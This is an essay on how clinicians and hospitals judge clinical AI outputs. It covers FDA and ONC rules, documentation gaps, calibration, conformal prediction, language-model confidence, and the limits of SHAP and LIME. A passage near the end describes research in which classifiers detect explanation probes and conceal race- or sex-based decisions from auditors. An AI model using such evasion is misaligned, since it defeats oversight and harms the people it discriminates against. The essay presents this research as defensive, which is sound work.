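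The pneumonia model would probably not be exempt. It fails the first condition if it analyses the X-ray image, although it could use the radiologist's written report. An estimate for a single disease is also likely to count as a specific diagnostic output. The FDA's concession covers some software that predicts cardiovascular events, but not software that predicts them within the next 24 hours. A decision about antibiotics in an emergency department may be just as urgent. A program that only listed the tests and treatments that guidelines suggest for adults with symptoms of pneumonia would have a much better chance of exemption.

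Clinicians may still use a model that loses the exemption, but the FDA oversees it as a device. The law thus lets them rely on an output either because they can review it or because a regulator oversees the system, which is a sensible division of labour. A weakness is that the exemption depends on what the maker intends the software to enable, so a program can qualify even if busy clinicians never review its output. The FDA says only that developers may need to test with users in some cases.

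### The repeal of the source-attribute rule

A second American rule, from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), required something close to a model card for many predictive tools. ONC runs the federal certification programme for health-record software. The US health department (HHS, 2023) reported that certified software supported care by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians. It expected the rule to give clinicians a consistent set of information for judging whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe.

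From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them as the items listed above, plus monitoring plans and the names of those who built and paid for the tool. The blog also describes Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval of treatments, in which vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and the figure rose to 84% after human review, so reviewers reversed 22 of every 38 decisions in which the AI had not approved the treatment. These figures do not prove that the payments influenced the AI, but a reviewer who knows about the payments has good reason to examine a refusal more closely.

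ONC has repealed the requirement in a final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on 28 October 2026. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, with a few provisions following on 1 January 2027. The old requirement therefore remains formally in force in early December 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the repeal covers the source attributes, the duty to keep them up to date, and the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools.

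ONC gave its reasons in the proposed rule of December 2025, which is on GovInfo. Developers had told the office that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use source attributes during care. ONC had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one, or that the requirement had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. In 2023 it had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, but it now understood that such benefits were not appearing. ONC also thought the requirement unfairly burdened certified developers, because the office had no power over many of their competitors.

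This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The requirement was less than a year old when ONC proposed to drop it, and hospitals that consult the documents before buying a model have no particular reason to say so publicly. The claim about clinicians also came from the companies that had to pay for the documents. ONC was probably still right that few physicians would read 31 items at a patient's bedside. But Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters on the proposal said the main readers were the hospital teams responsible for purchasing, safety and oversight. If so, bedside use is a poor measure of the documents' value. Those teams can still demand the same information in their contracts, and large hospitals may well do so, but small ones will find it harder to insist.

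The repeal does not affect the FDA's fourth condition, so a maker that relies on that condition to keep its software outside device regulation must still let clinicians review the basis for the software's recommendations. But makers generally judge for themselves whether they qualify, so a hospital cannot assume that anyone else has checked.

### Incomplete documents

ONC complained that nobody reads the documents, but many documents also leave out the items that matter most. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compared the documentation of 12 models from Epic, a large American supplier of health records, with 15 published reporting guidelines. The documents typically contained about two-fifths of the recommended items, with notable gaps in the evidence on reliability and fairness.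 *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, while the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were among the least often filled in. Most of those models have nothing to do with medicine, but a developer in any field might understandably prefer to describe how a model was made rather than where it fails.

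Hospitals can fill some of the gaps by testing a model on their own patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of surveyed hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated accuracy on local data and 44% had checked for bias. Many hospitals may therefore have no evidence beyond the supplier's documentation.

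### When an update changes the model

Even a complete document can go out of date as soon as the model is updated. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases in which users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a model's reasoning or behaviour. A physician can learn to work quite well with an opaque model by noticing over several months where it goes wrong. After an update, some of what she has learned may be false, even though her screen may look the same.

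Hospitals cannot avoid the problem by never updating the model, because changes in its surroundings can make it less accurate. Hatherley's examples include new record-keeping software that formats the same information differently, and a celebrity's diagnosis that brings in many more patients worried about a rare disease. Retraining can restore the model's accuracy, but its effects are hard to predict. Adding data sometimes lowers accuracy overall or for the group the model already serves worst, and training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model.

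Hatherley imagines a physician who enters a patient's details into an AI system and receives a diagnosis. After the system is updated, she enters the same details for a second patient, who is alike in every relevant respect, and receives a different diagnosis, which is not necessarily better. Two such patients could also receive different diagnoses at the same time if two hospitals buy the same product and each retrains it on local patients. A physician who works at both hospitals therefore cannot rely on her experience with the product at one when she uses it at the other.

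Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which the joint performance of people and a model fell sharply after an update, then recovered as the people adjusted. Decisions can get worse even when an update makes the model more accurate. Suppose a model is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, and physicians have learned to spot the kind of case it gets wrong, so they catch all 100 errors. An update fixes 60 of those errors but introduces 30 new ones, so the model is now right for 930 patients. The physicians still catch the 40 remaining old errors, but they miss all 30 new ones because these occur in cases where they have learned to trust the model.

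Hatherley discusses update compatibility as one remedy, which means preferring updates that preserve the correct answers users have come to expect. This may sacrifice some accuracy. An update that fixed 20 of the errors and introduced none would be right for only 920 patients, but it would not surprise physicians with new errors. He also considers explanations that contrast the old version with the new, and documentation that changes along with the model. He finds that all three remedies have significant limitations or risks. A hospital can at least insist that each update come with a list of the kinds of patients whose results have changed, since a physician can learn from a new version number only that her experience may no longer apply.

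### The document and the patient at hand

Suppose the hospital has unusually good documentation for its pneumonia model. The entries below are invented, but a developer could supply the same information for a real model.

| Item | Entry | What it tells the physician about the 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Estimates the chance that imaging will confirm pneumonia within 48 hours of arrival | It does not measure how ill the patient is |
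| Population | Adults in emergency departments; untested during chemotherapy | It has no tested basis if the patient is having chemotherapy |
| Inputs | Age, temperature, blood oxygen, blood tests, latest X-ray report | It already reflects low oxygen but not a swollen leg |
| Training data | Records from four city hospitals, 2019 to 2024 | It may be off if a new virus is spreading |
| Validation | Of patients given about 30%, 31% had pneumonia; with heart failure, 19% | It is probably too high if the patient has heart failure |
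| Known failures | Uses an old X-ray report if there is no new one | She should check the date of the report |
| Version | 4.2, installed in March; all results are for 4.2 | The test results apply to the program now running |

This is much more useful than 30% alone. If the patient has heart failure, the physician should put the chance of pneumonia closer to one in five, and she knows to check the date of the X-ray.

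Now suppose the patient is also 85, and the document reports that 38% of people over 80 with an estimate of about 30% had pneumonia. The patient belongs to both groups, but the document gives no figure for people over 80 with heart failure. That figure could be 19%, 38%, or something between or outside them. A longer document could cover more combinations, but there would soon be too few past cases of each, because ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 kinds of patient.

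The document shows that the model does not account for the swollen leg, so the physician knows that she must allow for it herself and look for a blood clot. But she cannot learn from the document how far to lower the 30%, because the developers had no data on swollen legs.

A document written months ago also cannot show that someone mistyped this patient's temperature this morning, or that the laboratory has not yet returned the white cell count, so the FDA wants the output itself to flag missing or unexpected inputs. In one of its examples, a program that uses the daily step counts of patients with lung disease also reports how many days of data are missing. With a similar note beside the 30%, the physician would know that the estimate was less reliable than usual, but not how much less.

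## How uncertainty should be reported and used

A less reliable estimate matters to the physician only if it could change what she does. To see when it could, she needs a rule for turning a probability into a decision.

### The treatment threshold

Suppose antibiotics do a patient with pneumonia an amount of good, b, and do a patient without it an amount of harm, c. If the chance of pneumonia is p, treatment has an expected benefit of p × b and an expected harm of (1 − p) × c. Treating is the better choice when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to:

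p > c / (b + c)

If needless treatment does 1 unit of harm and needed treatment does 4 units of good, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. The two physicians who disagreed about a 20% risk of infection applied this rule with different values of b and c.

At 30%, treatment has an expected net benefit of 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 units, so the physician should give the antibiotics. But suppose that only 15% of the patients for whom the model displays 30% actually have pneumonia. The net benefit is then 0.15 × 4 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.25 units, and treatment does more harm than good on average. The physician would make the wrong decision despite applying the rule correctly, and she couldn't detect the error from what is on her screen. If 45% of these patients had pneumonia instead, the model's error would do no harm, because she should treat at that rate too.

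If 30% is still the best single estimate, adding a range of 20% to 40% doesn't change the decision, because the expected benefit depends only on the average chance. A wide range does give her more reason to look for further evidence before deciding, since that evidence is more likely to bring the estimate below 20%.

### Calibration and how to measure it

The rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that among all the cases to which it gives a certain probability, such as 30%, the predicted event happens that often.

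Many models are not calibrated when they come out of training. A neural network that chooses among several diagnoses usually produces a score for each, and the scores add up to 1. They look like probabilities, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that nothing in the calculation forces them to match real frequencies. Developers can correct the scores afterwards with cases they kept out of the training data.

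To check calibration, a hospital sorts past patients into bins by the model's estimate and counts how many in each bin had the disease. This invented table does so for 1,000 patients:

| Model's estimate | Patients | Had pneumonia | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 400 | 36 | 9% | 1 point |
| About 30% | 400 | 124 | 31% | 1 point |
| About 60% | 200 | 124 | 62% | 2 points |

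A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the patients. Here it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 percentage points, which is very good. But it ignores the direction of each gap, and a large gap in a small bin may barely change it, so a physician learns more from the row that contains her patient.

Even that row can mislead her. Suppose 100 of the 400 patients in the middle row also had heart failure, and 19 of those had pneumonia. Of the other 300, 105 did, or 35%. The model's estimate was 11 points too high for the smaller group and 5 points too low for the larger one, and the errors nearly cancelled. Someone who checks only the whole row finds an accurate model. But a patient with heart failure has a 19% chance of pneumonia, just below the treatment threshold. (With only 100 such patients, chance could easily move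 that figure by several points, so this is a close call.)

The remedy is multicalibration, which calibrates the model within many groups at once, including overlapping groups. It needs far more data than ordinary calibration, and Hullman and colleagues consider the amount impractical in many common settings, such as choosing among a fairly large number of diagnoses.

A calibrated model can also be uninformative. In the table, 284 of the 1,000 patients had pneumonia. A model that displayed 28.4% for everyone would be perfectly calibrated, and a physician who followed it would give everyone antibiotics. The model also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to patients who have the disease than to those who don't. The AUC measures this, so a hospital should ask for both the AUC and a calibration table.

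### What the physician knows and the model does not

Hullman and colleagues point out that comparing the model's calibrated probability with the threshold gives the best decision only if the physician has no relevant information that the model lacks. People who recommend showing calibrated probabilities seldom state this condition. A physician who has such information can do worse by trusting the model's probability than by trusting her own evidence.

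The swollen leg shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a study had found a swollen leg in 5% of breathless patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it, and that these rates hold for patients to whom the model gives a 30% chance of pneumonia. Of 1,000 such patients, 300 have pneumonia. A swollen leg is present in 15 of those 300 and in 140 of the other 700, so only 15 of the 155 patients with a swollen leg, or about 10%, have pneumonia. The physician should therefore not treat this patient for pneumonia on the basis of the model's 30%, even though it was perfectly calibrated.

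Few physicians have such a study available. In practice, they combine the model's figure with their own impression. Researchers have tested whether displaying a figure helps them do this.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment in which 72 people predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, participants made a prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them also saw how many times out of 10 the AI was right on similar cases. These participants adopted the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, as they should have, but their final predictions were no more accurate than those of people who saw no confidence figure.

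The researchers' explanation is that the participants and the AI had trouble with the same cases. People mostly agreed with the AI already when it was confident, and had no better answer of their own when it was not. This is plausible, but with 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

### When calibrated confidence is not enough

A confidence figure may fail to help even when it is perfectly calibrated. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) assumes that if a sensible person would treat one patient, she would also treat any patient for whom both her own confidence and the model's are higher. The paper proves that in some situations no policy that meets this condition gives the best decisions, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative.

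An invented example with 600 patients shows how this can happen. Each cell gives the number who had pneumonia:

| | Physician thinks it less likely | Physician thinks it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate is 10% | 15 of 60 (25%) | 5 of 140 (4%) |
| Model's estimate is 30% | 15 of 100 (15%) | 105 of 300 (35%) |

The model is calibrated, since 20 of the 200 patients it put at 10% (top row) had pneumonia, as did 120 of the 400 it put at 30% (bottom row). The physician's impression is also informative, because 25% of the patients she thought more likely to have pneumonia had it, against 19% of the others. But in the left-hand column, the patients at 10% had pneumonia more often than those at 30%. The patients at 10% might include people with weak immune systems, who show few of the signs that she and the model rely on. Those at 30% might include people with heart failure, which she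 recognised but the model misclassified as infection.

With a treatment threshold of 20%, the best policy is to treat the 25% group and the 35% group. But both the physician and the model have low confidence about the 25% group, and a physician who treats those patients must, to be consistent, treat everyone else as well. Her best consistent policy is to treat only the 35% group, which leaves the 25% group without antibiotics.

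Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model's confidence "human-aligned" if such reversals do not occur. They prove that a hospital can prevent them by calibrating the model separately for each level of the physician's own confidence. The physician would record her impression before seeing the model's figure. That figure would then be 25%, 4%, 15% or 35%, and the threshold rule would work again. The hospital would first need many past cases in which physicians had recorded their impressions.

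The two researchers looked for evidence in an existing collection of 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans on four tasks. With the AI's help, people did better than they had alone on all four tasks, but better than the AI alone on only one, recognising American cities in photographs. That task also had the best alignment, but the tasks differed in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution about this result.

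Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then ran an experiment with 703 people, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). In each round of a card game, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. All three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers chose which cards players saw so that their impressions fitted the AI's probabilities well in two groups and badly in the third. When their initial guess was not the best one, players in the two well-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the third.

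A fourth group saw the same unhelpful selection of cards as the poorly aligned group, but with AI figures that the researchers had recalibrated to the players' confidence. The improvement was only about 2 points. This smaller number is the better guide to what a hospital might gain, because a hospital can change the figure it displays but not the evidence its physicians have seen. The theorem is therefore a good reason to test a display on its intended users, but it does not yet justify expecting much from realignment.

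### Prediction sets

A single probability is less convenient when there are many possible answers. The alternative is a prediction set, a list of answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The usual way to build one is called conformal prediction, and its simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. The hospital sets aside some past patients with known diagnoses whose records the developers did not use for training, say 99 of them.
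2. It gives each of them a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If the model gave 0.70 to heart failure and the patient had heart failure, the score is 0.30. High scores mark the patients on whom the model did badly.
3. It sorts the scores from low to high and finds the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. (If the result is not a whole number, it rounds up.) Suppose the 90th score is 0.85.
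4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

Suppose the model gives the breathless patient a probability of 0.45 for heart failure, 0.30 for pneumonia, 0.17 for a blood clot, 0.05 for asthma and 0.03 for anything else. The set is heart failure, pneumonia and blood clot. For a patient with 0.92 for asthma, the set would contain only asthma, so the size of the set shows how uncertain the model is.

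If the new patient and the 99 earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the method guarantees that the set will contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or its probabilities are poorly calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets.

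### Why 90% coverage is not a promise about this patient

The guarantee is an average over patients and over the sets of 99 patients that the hospital might have drawn. With 99 patients, a particular hospital's long-run rate will typically be within about 3 points of 90%. Four times as many patients would halve that spread.

The average over patients causes more trouble, because results for one group can fall well below it. Suppose the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of 800 younger patients and for 70% of 200 patients over 80. That makes 760 + 140 = 900 out of 1,000, which is the promised 90%, but the sets miss the diagnosis for three in ten of the oldest patients. A hospital can run the procedure separately for each age group if it has enough past cases in each. Mathematicians have shown that no method can guarantee 90% for practically every individual patient without assumptions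 about how the data arise.

A 95% conformal prediction set does not necessarily have a 95% chance of containing the patient's disease. Some versions of the method occasionally return an empty set, which cannot contain it. People who recommend the method sometimes overlook this. For example, *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes a 95% set containing diseases B and D and says the patient has one of them "with 95% probability".

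Coverage can also fail when the population changes. If a new virus arrives, this winter's patients are no longer exchangeable with last year's, and the true diagnosis may be missing from far more than 10% of the sets. Some versions of the method give more weight to relevant past cases, which requires some knowledge of what has changed. Others adjust the cut-off after recent misses, so they need the correct diagnoses promptly.

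A prediction set also omits the probabilities that a physician needs to apply the treatment threshold. A physician who sees "heart failure, pneumonia, blood clot" cannot tell which diagnosis is most likely or whether the chance of pneumonia is above 20%. The procedure also doesn't account for how dangerous each disease is. It would exclude a blood clot with a probability of 12%, even though that is a high risk of something that can kill within hours. Clinicians have told researchers that they would use such sets to rule out critical conditions, which is the use for which a set based on probability alone is least safe. The hospital should display the probabilities next to the set, or use a lower cut-off for diseases that are too dangerous to miss.

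### Experiments with prediction sets

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often.

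People with conformal sets were more accurate than both other groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw three answers. The conformal sets were shorter on average, and they helped most when they contained only one answer. They did not consistently save time. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was more accurate than the people with sets. On the emotion task it was right 67% of the time, so people would have been more accurate if they had always accepted it.

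A larger experiment had more mixed results. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, had 600 people label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Most of the images were distorted with effects such as blur or frost, to imitate conditions the model was not trained for. Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the model's top answer, 64% with its top ten and 66% with a conformal set.

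On distorted images that the model still classified easily, people did worst with the sets, with 80% accuracy against 90% with the single top answer. On hard distorted images with relatively short sets, which still averaged 30 labels, people did better with the sets. They were right 45% of the time, against 17% with the top answer, which was wrong for every one of these images. Long lists also had a drawback. When people with sets mislabeled an undistorted image, the correct label was in the set 60% of the time.

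Sets therefore seem most useful when the model's top answer is likely to be wrong and the list is short enough to read. Neither experiment involved experts or serious consequences. A physician choosing among five diagnoses has a much shorter list to search and knows more about each item.

### Declining to decide

The threshold rule assumed that the physician could only treat or not treat. Often she can also order a test, ask a colleague or wait, and Hullman and colleagues count such abstention as one more action with its own loss. Suppose a scan would settle whether the patient has pneumonia, and its delay, radiation and expense together equal 0.4 units of harm. Treating at once has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 1, because the patient may not need treatment. Sending the patient home untreated has an expected loss of p × 4. The scan is the best choice when both of these losses are above 0.4,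 which happens when p is between 10% and 60%.

At 30%, the expected losses are 0.7 for treating, 1.2 for not treating and 0.4 for the scan. Antibiotics are therefore the best choice only when the scan is not an option. If the scan's expected loss were above 0.7, or the patient were too ill to wait for it, the physician should treat at once.

A hospital can build the same idea into the system, so that it withholds uncertain outputs and refers those patients to a specialist. This helps only if the specialist does better than the system on those cases. The people who predicted incomes did no better than the AI when it was unsure, so referring those cases to them would not have improved accuracy. In the image experiment, by contrast, withholding the model's answers would have helped on the hard distorted images with the longest sets. People without help identified 52% of these images correctly,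 while people who saw the model's top ten answers identified only 30%.

Abstention also withholds many right answers when a model's confidence does not separate them well from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated language model that answers 25% of factual questions wrongly and whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers, or 390 for every 1,000 questions. With an AUC of 0.85, the highest they found in published studies of factual questions, the loss was still about 28%. The loss fell below 5% only at an AUC of 0.95 or more.

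Whether withholding that many answers is acceptable depends on what happens to the withheld cases. A public chatbot that refuses half of all answerable questions is of little use, but a hospital system loses very little by sending half its cases to a radiologist who would have read them anyway.

### Language models' confidence

A language model can express its confidence in several ways, and these often conflict. It computes a probability for each word it might produce, which engineers can read but users normally do not see. It can state a percentage if asked. Its wording may also sound more or less sure, whatever the probabilities are.

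In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read questions with language models' explanations of their answers, then estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

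The researchers also had the models write versions that began with phrases such as "I am not sure". In the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal probability, the only ones analysed, readers judged the answers' reliability considerably more accurately. But when participants had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, they did not get more of them right. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find a better one. A physician who can order a test is in a stronger position, because she can act on a warning without knowing the answer.

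The models in that study, from GPT-3.5 to a version of GPT-4o, are now old, but more recent ones still state their confidence unreliably. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models to give their confidence as a percentage. They graded the responses with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so a wrong answer receives a penalty of 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a calibrated random baseline even though their answers were reasonably accurate. Small models can be worse still. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

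A model's stated chance of success can be informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometry and estimated its chance of settling each one. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its estimates had an AUC of 0.714, so they gave some indication of which conjectures it would settle. That is useful for deciding what to try next, but weak support for acting on any single answer.

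An AI's stated confidence may be least helpful when people most need it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) reports on quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers and confidence figures, then made a final choice. The teams did better than either the people or the agents alone. But when a team and an agent disagreed, using the agent's confidence to choose between them was little better than chance. In another part, an agent interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately muted the agent for the rest of the game.

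Yona and colleagues propose training models to use wording that matches their internal uncertainty. "I am uncertain" would then mean that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. This aim is sensible and easier to achieve than determining which answers are true. However, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge, such wording would not reveal errors that a model repeats every time.

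A hospital does not have to wait for such training. It can record a language model's stated percentages, compare them with what turned out to be true, and draw up the same kind of table as for any other forecast. If diagnoses stated with 90% confidence prove correct 60% of the time, the hospital can display 60% instead. But if the model states 90% for nearly every patient, the corrected figure will be 60% for nearly every patient too, and the physician won't be able to use it to judge which diagnoses are more likely to be correct.

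## Whether an explanation describes what the model did

When a model's confidence does not show which of its diagnoses to believe, a physician may look at its explanations instead, but an explanation can make medical sense without describing how the model reached its answer. Suppose the 30% chance of pneumonia comes with a written explanation that cites the cough, the raised white cell count and the clear X-ray. The model may instead have relied on the fact that a nurse had already ordered a blood culture, which nurses do more often for patients who look ill.

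An explanation can be plausible, because it fits what a competent reader would expect, without being faithful to what the model did. Only a faithful explanation is evidence about the model. If the model would produce the same plausible explanation whether the white cell count or the blood culture had made the difference to its output, a physician can't learn from the explanation which one did.

An unfaithful explanation may still help by reminding her to look at the X-ray. What she sees there is evidence about the patient, but the explanation gives her no reason to trust the 30% more. A faithful explanation can be most valuable when it is implausible. If she learns that the 30% depended on the blood culture order, she knows that it partly reflects a nurse's opinion, which she should not count twice.

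### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Feature attributions look safer than written explanations because a program computes them by running the model. To explain one patient's output, LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the record's features to the results, giving most influence to the copies closest to the original, and presents the weights as the explanation. SHAP also runs the model on altered copies, but divides the output among the record's features using a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a joint payoff among the players of a game.

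With two inputs, the Shapley calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the model uses only blood oxygen and white cell count. The breathless patient has low oxygen and a raised count, and the program compares her with someone for whom both are normal. It runs the model on all four combinations:

| Blood oxygen | White cell count | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 10% |
| Low | Normal | 20% |
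| Normal | Raised | 14% |
| Low | Raised | 30% |

The program has to divide the 20-point rise from 10% to 30% between the oxygen and the white cell count. If it changes the oxygen first, the oxygen adds 10 points and the count then adds another 10. If it changes the count first, the count adds 4 points and the oxygen then adds 16. The Shapley value of each input is the average of the points it adds in the two orders, which is (10 + 16) / 2 = 13 for oxygen and (10 + 4) / 2 = 7 for the count. Three inputs have six possible orders and ten inputs have more than 3.6 million, so in practice the program estimates the averages from a sample of orders.

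### What the scores depend on

The 13 points for oxygen depend on the choice of comparison patient, or baseline. If the program instead compares the patient with someone who also has low oxygen, the oxygen gets no credit at all. If the comparison patient has very low oxygen, for which the model gives 35% with a normal count and 50% with a raised one, the same calculation gives the patient's oxygen a large negative score:

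| Comparison patient | Output for comparison patient | Score for oxygen | Score for white cell count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal oxygen, normal count | 10% | +13 | +7 |
| Low oxygen, normal count | 20% | 0 | +10 |
| Very low oxygen, normal count | 35% | −17.5 | +12.5 |

All three rows correctly describe the same model and the same patient. They explain why her estimate differs from that of a healthy person, a typical breathless patient and a very ill one, respectively. SHAP usually averages over a set of comparison patients from the training data. A hospital that displays the scores should therefore state who those patients were, because otherwise the physician will probably assume the comparison is with a healthy person.

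Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose the model uses only oxygen, but the record also contains the breathing rate, which goes up whenever oxygen goes down. One version of SHAP changes each input separately. It correctly gives all 20 points to oxygen, but it runs the model on combinations that hardly any patient has, such as low oxygen with normal breathing. Another version uses the model's average output for real patients with a given breathing rate. Because the breathing rate indicates the oxygen level, this version gives each input 10 points, although the model never uses the breathing rate.

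*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that found the same fault in this second version. It also cites a case in which SHAP and integrated gradients, another popular method, give different scores and it is unclear which is correct. A physician who sees two conflicting charts can't assume that one of them contains a mistake.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Training on the same data can produce two equally accurate models, one of which relies more on oxygen and the other more on breathing rate. Unless it leaves the two inputs unranked, a ranking must either change when retraining replaces one model with the other or be wrong about one of them. So if a physician finds that breathing rate has overtaken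 oxygen after an update, the change may have no medical importance.

### Models built to look innocent

A dishonest supplier can exploit the altered copies of records on which LIME and SHAP depend, because random changes produce odd combinations of features. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a program to tell these copies from real records. They then built classifiers that decided purely by race or sex when a record looked real, and by a harmless feature when it looked like an altered copy.

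The researchers tried this on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. When they used one harmless feature, LIME ranked it first for every defendant and community in the test data and for 91% of the loan applicants. For one defendant, the weight LIME gave to race went from −0.42 to zero, although race still determined the prediction.

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. It stopped ranking race or sex as the most important feature in 84% to 100% of cases when the classifier used one harmless feature, but in only about 70% when it used two. The classifiers built to fool SHAP also made the same predictions as the original biased rule on only 75% to 91% of real cases, while those built to fool LIME always matched it. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so using both methods makes deception harder. Later work such as *SHLIME*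 (2025) proposes further defences.

Simply counting predictions by race would have exposed the classifiers that fooled LIME, because they gave every Black defendant in the Florida data one label and everyone else the other. An auditor who suspects discrimination should start with the outputs for real people, and should be wary of treating a supplier's attribution chart as evidence that the model does not discriminate.

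### What the scores cannot establish

Attributions can also mislead when nobody is cheating. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one cannot, in general, infer from a positive score that increasing the input would raise the output, or from a score of zero that the model does not use the input. People commonly make both inferences.

The theorem covers every method with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the patient's output and the average output for the baseline. Linearity means that if the model only adds together separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

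Suppose a model's only input is a patient's oxygen level, and it gives 10% at the baseline level of 97% and 30% at her level of 90%. Completeness requires the score to equal the difference, +20, whatever the model does at other levels. If her oxygen fell to 88%, one such model might give 35%. Another might give 25%, perhaps because most patients with such low oxygen in the training data had heart failure. Both models get the same score for this patient, so the physician can't tell from it whether a further fall would raise or lower the estimate.

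Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two ways in which a model might behave near a patient. Anyone who uses the scores alone to decide between the two therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a coin toss. The proof makes two assumptions:

- The input can take a continuous range of values around the patient's own, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question.
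- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in one way near the patient and in another way far from her. Neural networks of moderate size are, but a simple weighted sum is not.

Under these assumptions, the theorem rules out two common uses of the scores unless the user knows more about the model. The scores can't reliably tell an applicant whether raising or lowering an input would improve her chances, or tell an auditor whether a model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain entry requirements had no effect on the measured survival benefit, which may be true but doesn't follow from the values.

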